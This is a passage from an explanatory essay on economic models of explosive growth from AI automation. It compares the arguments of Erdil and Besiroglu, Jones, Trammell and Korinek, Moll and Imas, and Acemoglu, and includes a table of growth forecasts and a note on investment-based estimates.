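In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can already do nearly all human work. Their main argument is that such an economy has increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of factories and workers should double output if technology stays the same, but a larger economy also does more research, so output more than doubles.

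For most of history, extra food supported more people, who had more ideas and grew more food. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but machine workers would restore it.

The American return to research of 0.32 refers to output per person. Labour earns about two thirds of income, so the return measured by the productivity of all inputs together is about 0.2. At that rate, each doubling of the machine economy would make its capital about 15% more productive, so the next doubling would take about 13% less time. If the first doubling took three years, close to Binder's estimate for factories at today's operating hours, the infinite series of doublings would take about 23 years. Like Yudkowsky's chip engineers, the economy would hit physical limits long before the series ended.

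Land and minerals weaken the argument for accelerating growth because nobody can manufacture more of them. Growth keeps accelerating only if their share of income stays below the return to research, here 0.2. The share is probably below that now. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between these inputs and machines is below 1, their share rises as machines multiply, and growth slows again once it passes 20%. Increasing returns could therefore produce several very fast doublings without growth accelerating forever.

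Erdil and Besiroglu also expect a rapid wave of automation to produce a large one-off gain by itself. How fast output grows during the wave depends on how long it lasts, and they disagree with Jones and Tonetti about its length. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines do everything, but they expect slow growth in the decades before then.

The same arithmetic shows why Trammell and Korinek expect more from automating production than from automating research. Suppose machines do all production but people still do all research. Output is then B·K, and every improvement in B raises the growth rate, so growth keeps rising even if B improves by only 1% a year.

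Suppose instead that machines do all the research but people are still needed for production. A 1% rise in output pays for 1% more research, which eventually raises output by another 0.32%. That increase pays for more research, which adds a further 0.1%. Each round is smaller than the last, and together the extra rounds add only 0.47%. Automated research could still make people much richer for a while, since it would replace a limited number of scientists with a huge number of machines. But growth would keep accelerating only if the return to research were above 1, about three times the American figure of 0.32.

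### What forecasters now expect

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they call themselves extremely bullish about AI and think an explosion in its abilities is already happening. They suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline, but stress that it is not a forecast. After 15 years, people would be twice as rich at 4.7% annual growth and ten times as rich at 16.6%. Moll and Imas think few people would predict a tenfold increase if asked about income directly.

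They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- Machines have to take over work quickly throughout the economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human attention or scarce materials.
- Firms have to find buyers and be willing to invest.
- AI-assisted cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

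The second condition is the Baumol effect and probably the strongest part of their case. The last condition seems too strict, because Binder's automated factories double in a few years without any new technology. Moll has published a bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a useful test of the most extreme predictions, but Moll would still win it if growth reached 12%, which would contradict the essay.

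People who work on AI mostly expect faster growth. According to Moll and Imas, Amodei says AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from the rapid change around them. But Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario labelled "extreme".

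| Forecast or scenario | What it assumes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | AI abilities keep growing explosively | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Jones, fast path | All machines improve like computers | 13% by 2040 | 6 years |
| Amodei | AI succeeds in transforming the economy | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
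| Bayesian Investor | Robots match people at general work by about 2030 | At least 30% by 2040 | 2.6 years or less |

Jones expects something between business as usual and a dramatic acceleration. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his summer article, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, and that AI is likely to transform the economy over several decades. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

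Some economists expect much less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Both estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI.

A newer sceptical commentary, The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), calls Amodei's forecast an illusion. It estimates that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up only about 20% of the American economy, and so raise total output by 20%. If inputs stayed in their current sectors and σ were 0.5, the gain would be only 11%. But even a 20% gain would be large if it came within ten years, because it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth, nearly doubling it over that decade.

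Companies' spending offers another way to estimate growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that technology companies keep building data centres until one more would earn no profit. On that assumption, current investment implies that GDP will be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher by 2030, or about 1 to 12 extra points of growth a year over four years. The range depends mainly on whether AI-driven production expands to 8% or 39% of the economy. The method also measures what companies believe, and a company that doubts all its data centres will recover their cost may still build them for fear of falling behind its rivals.
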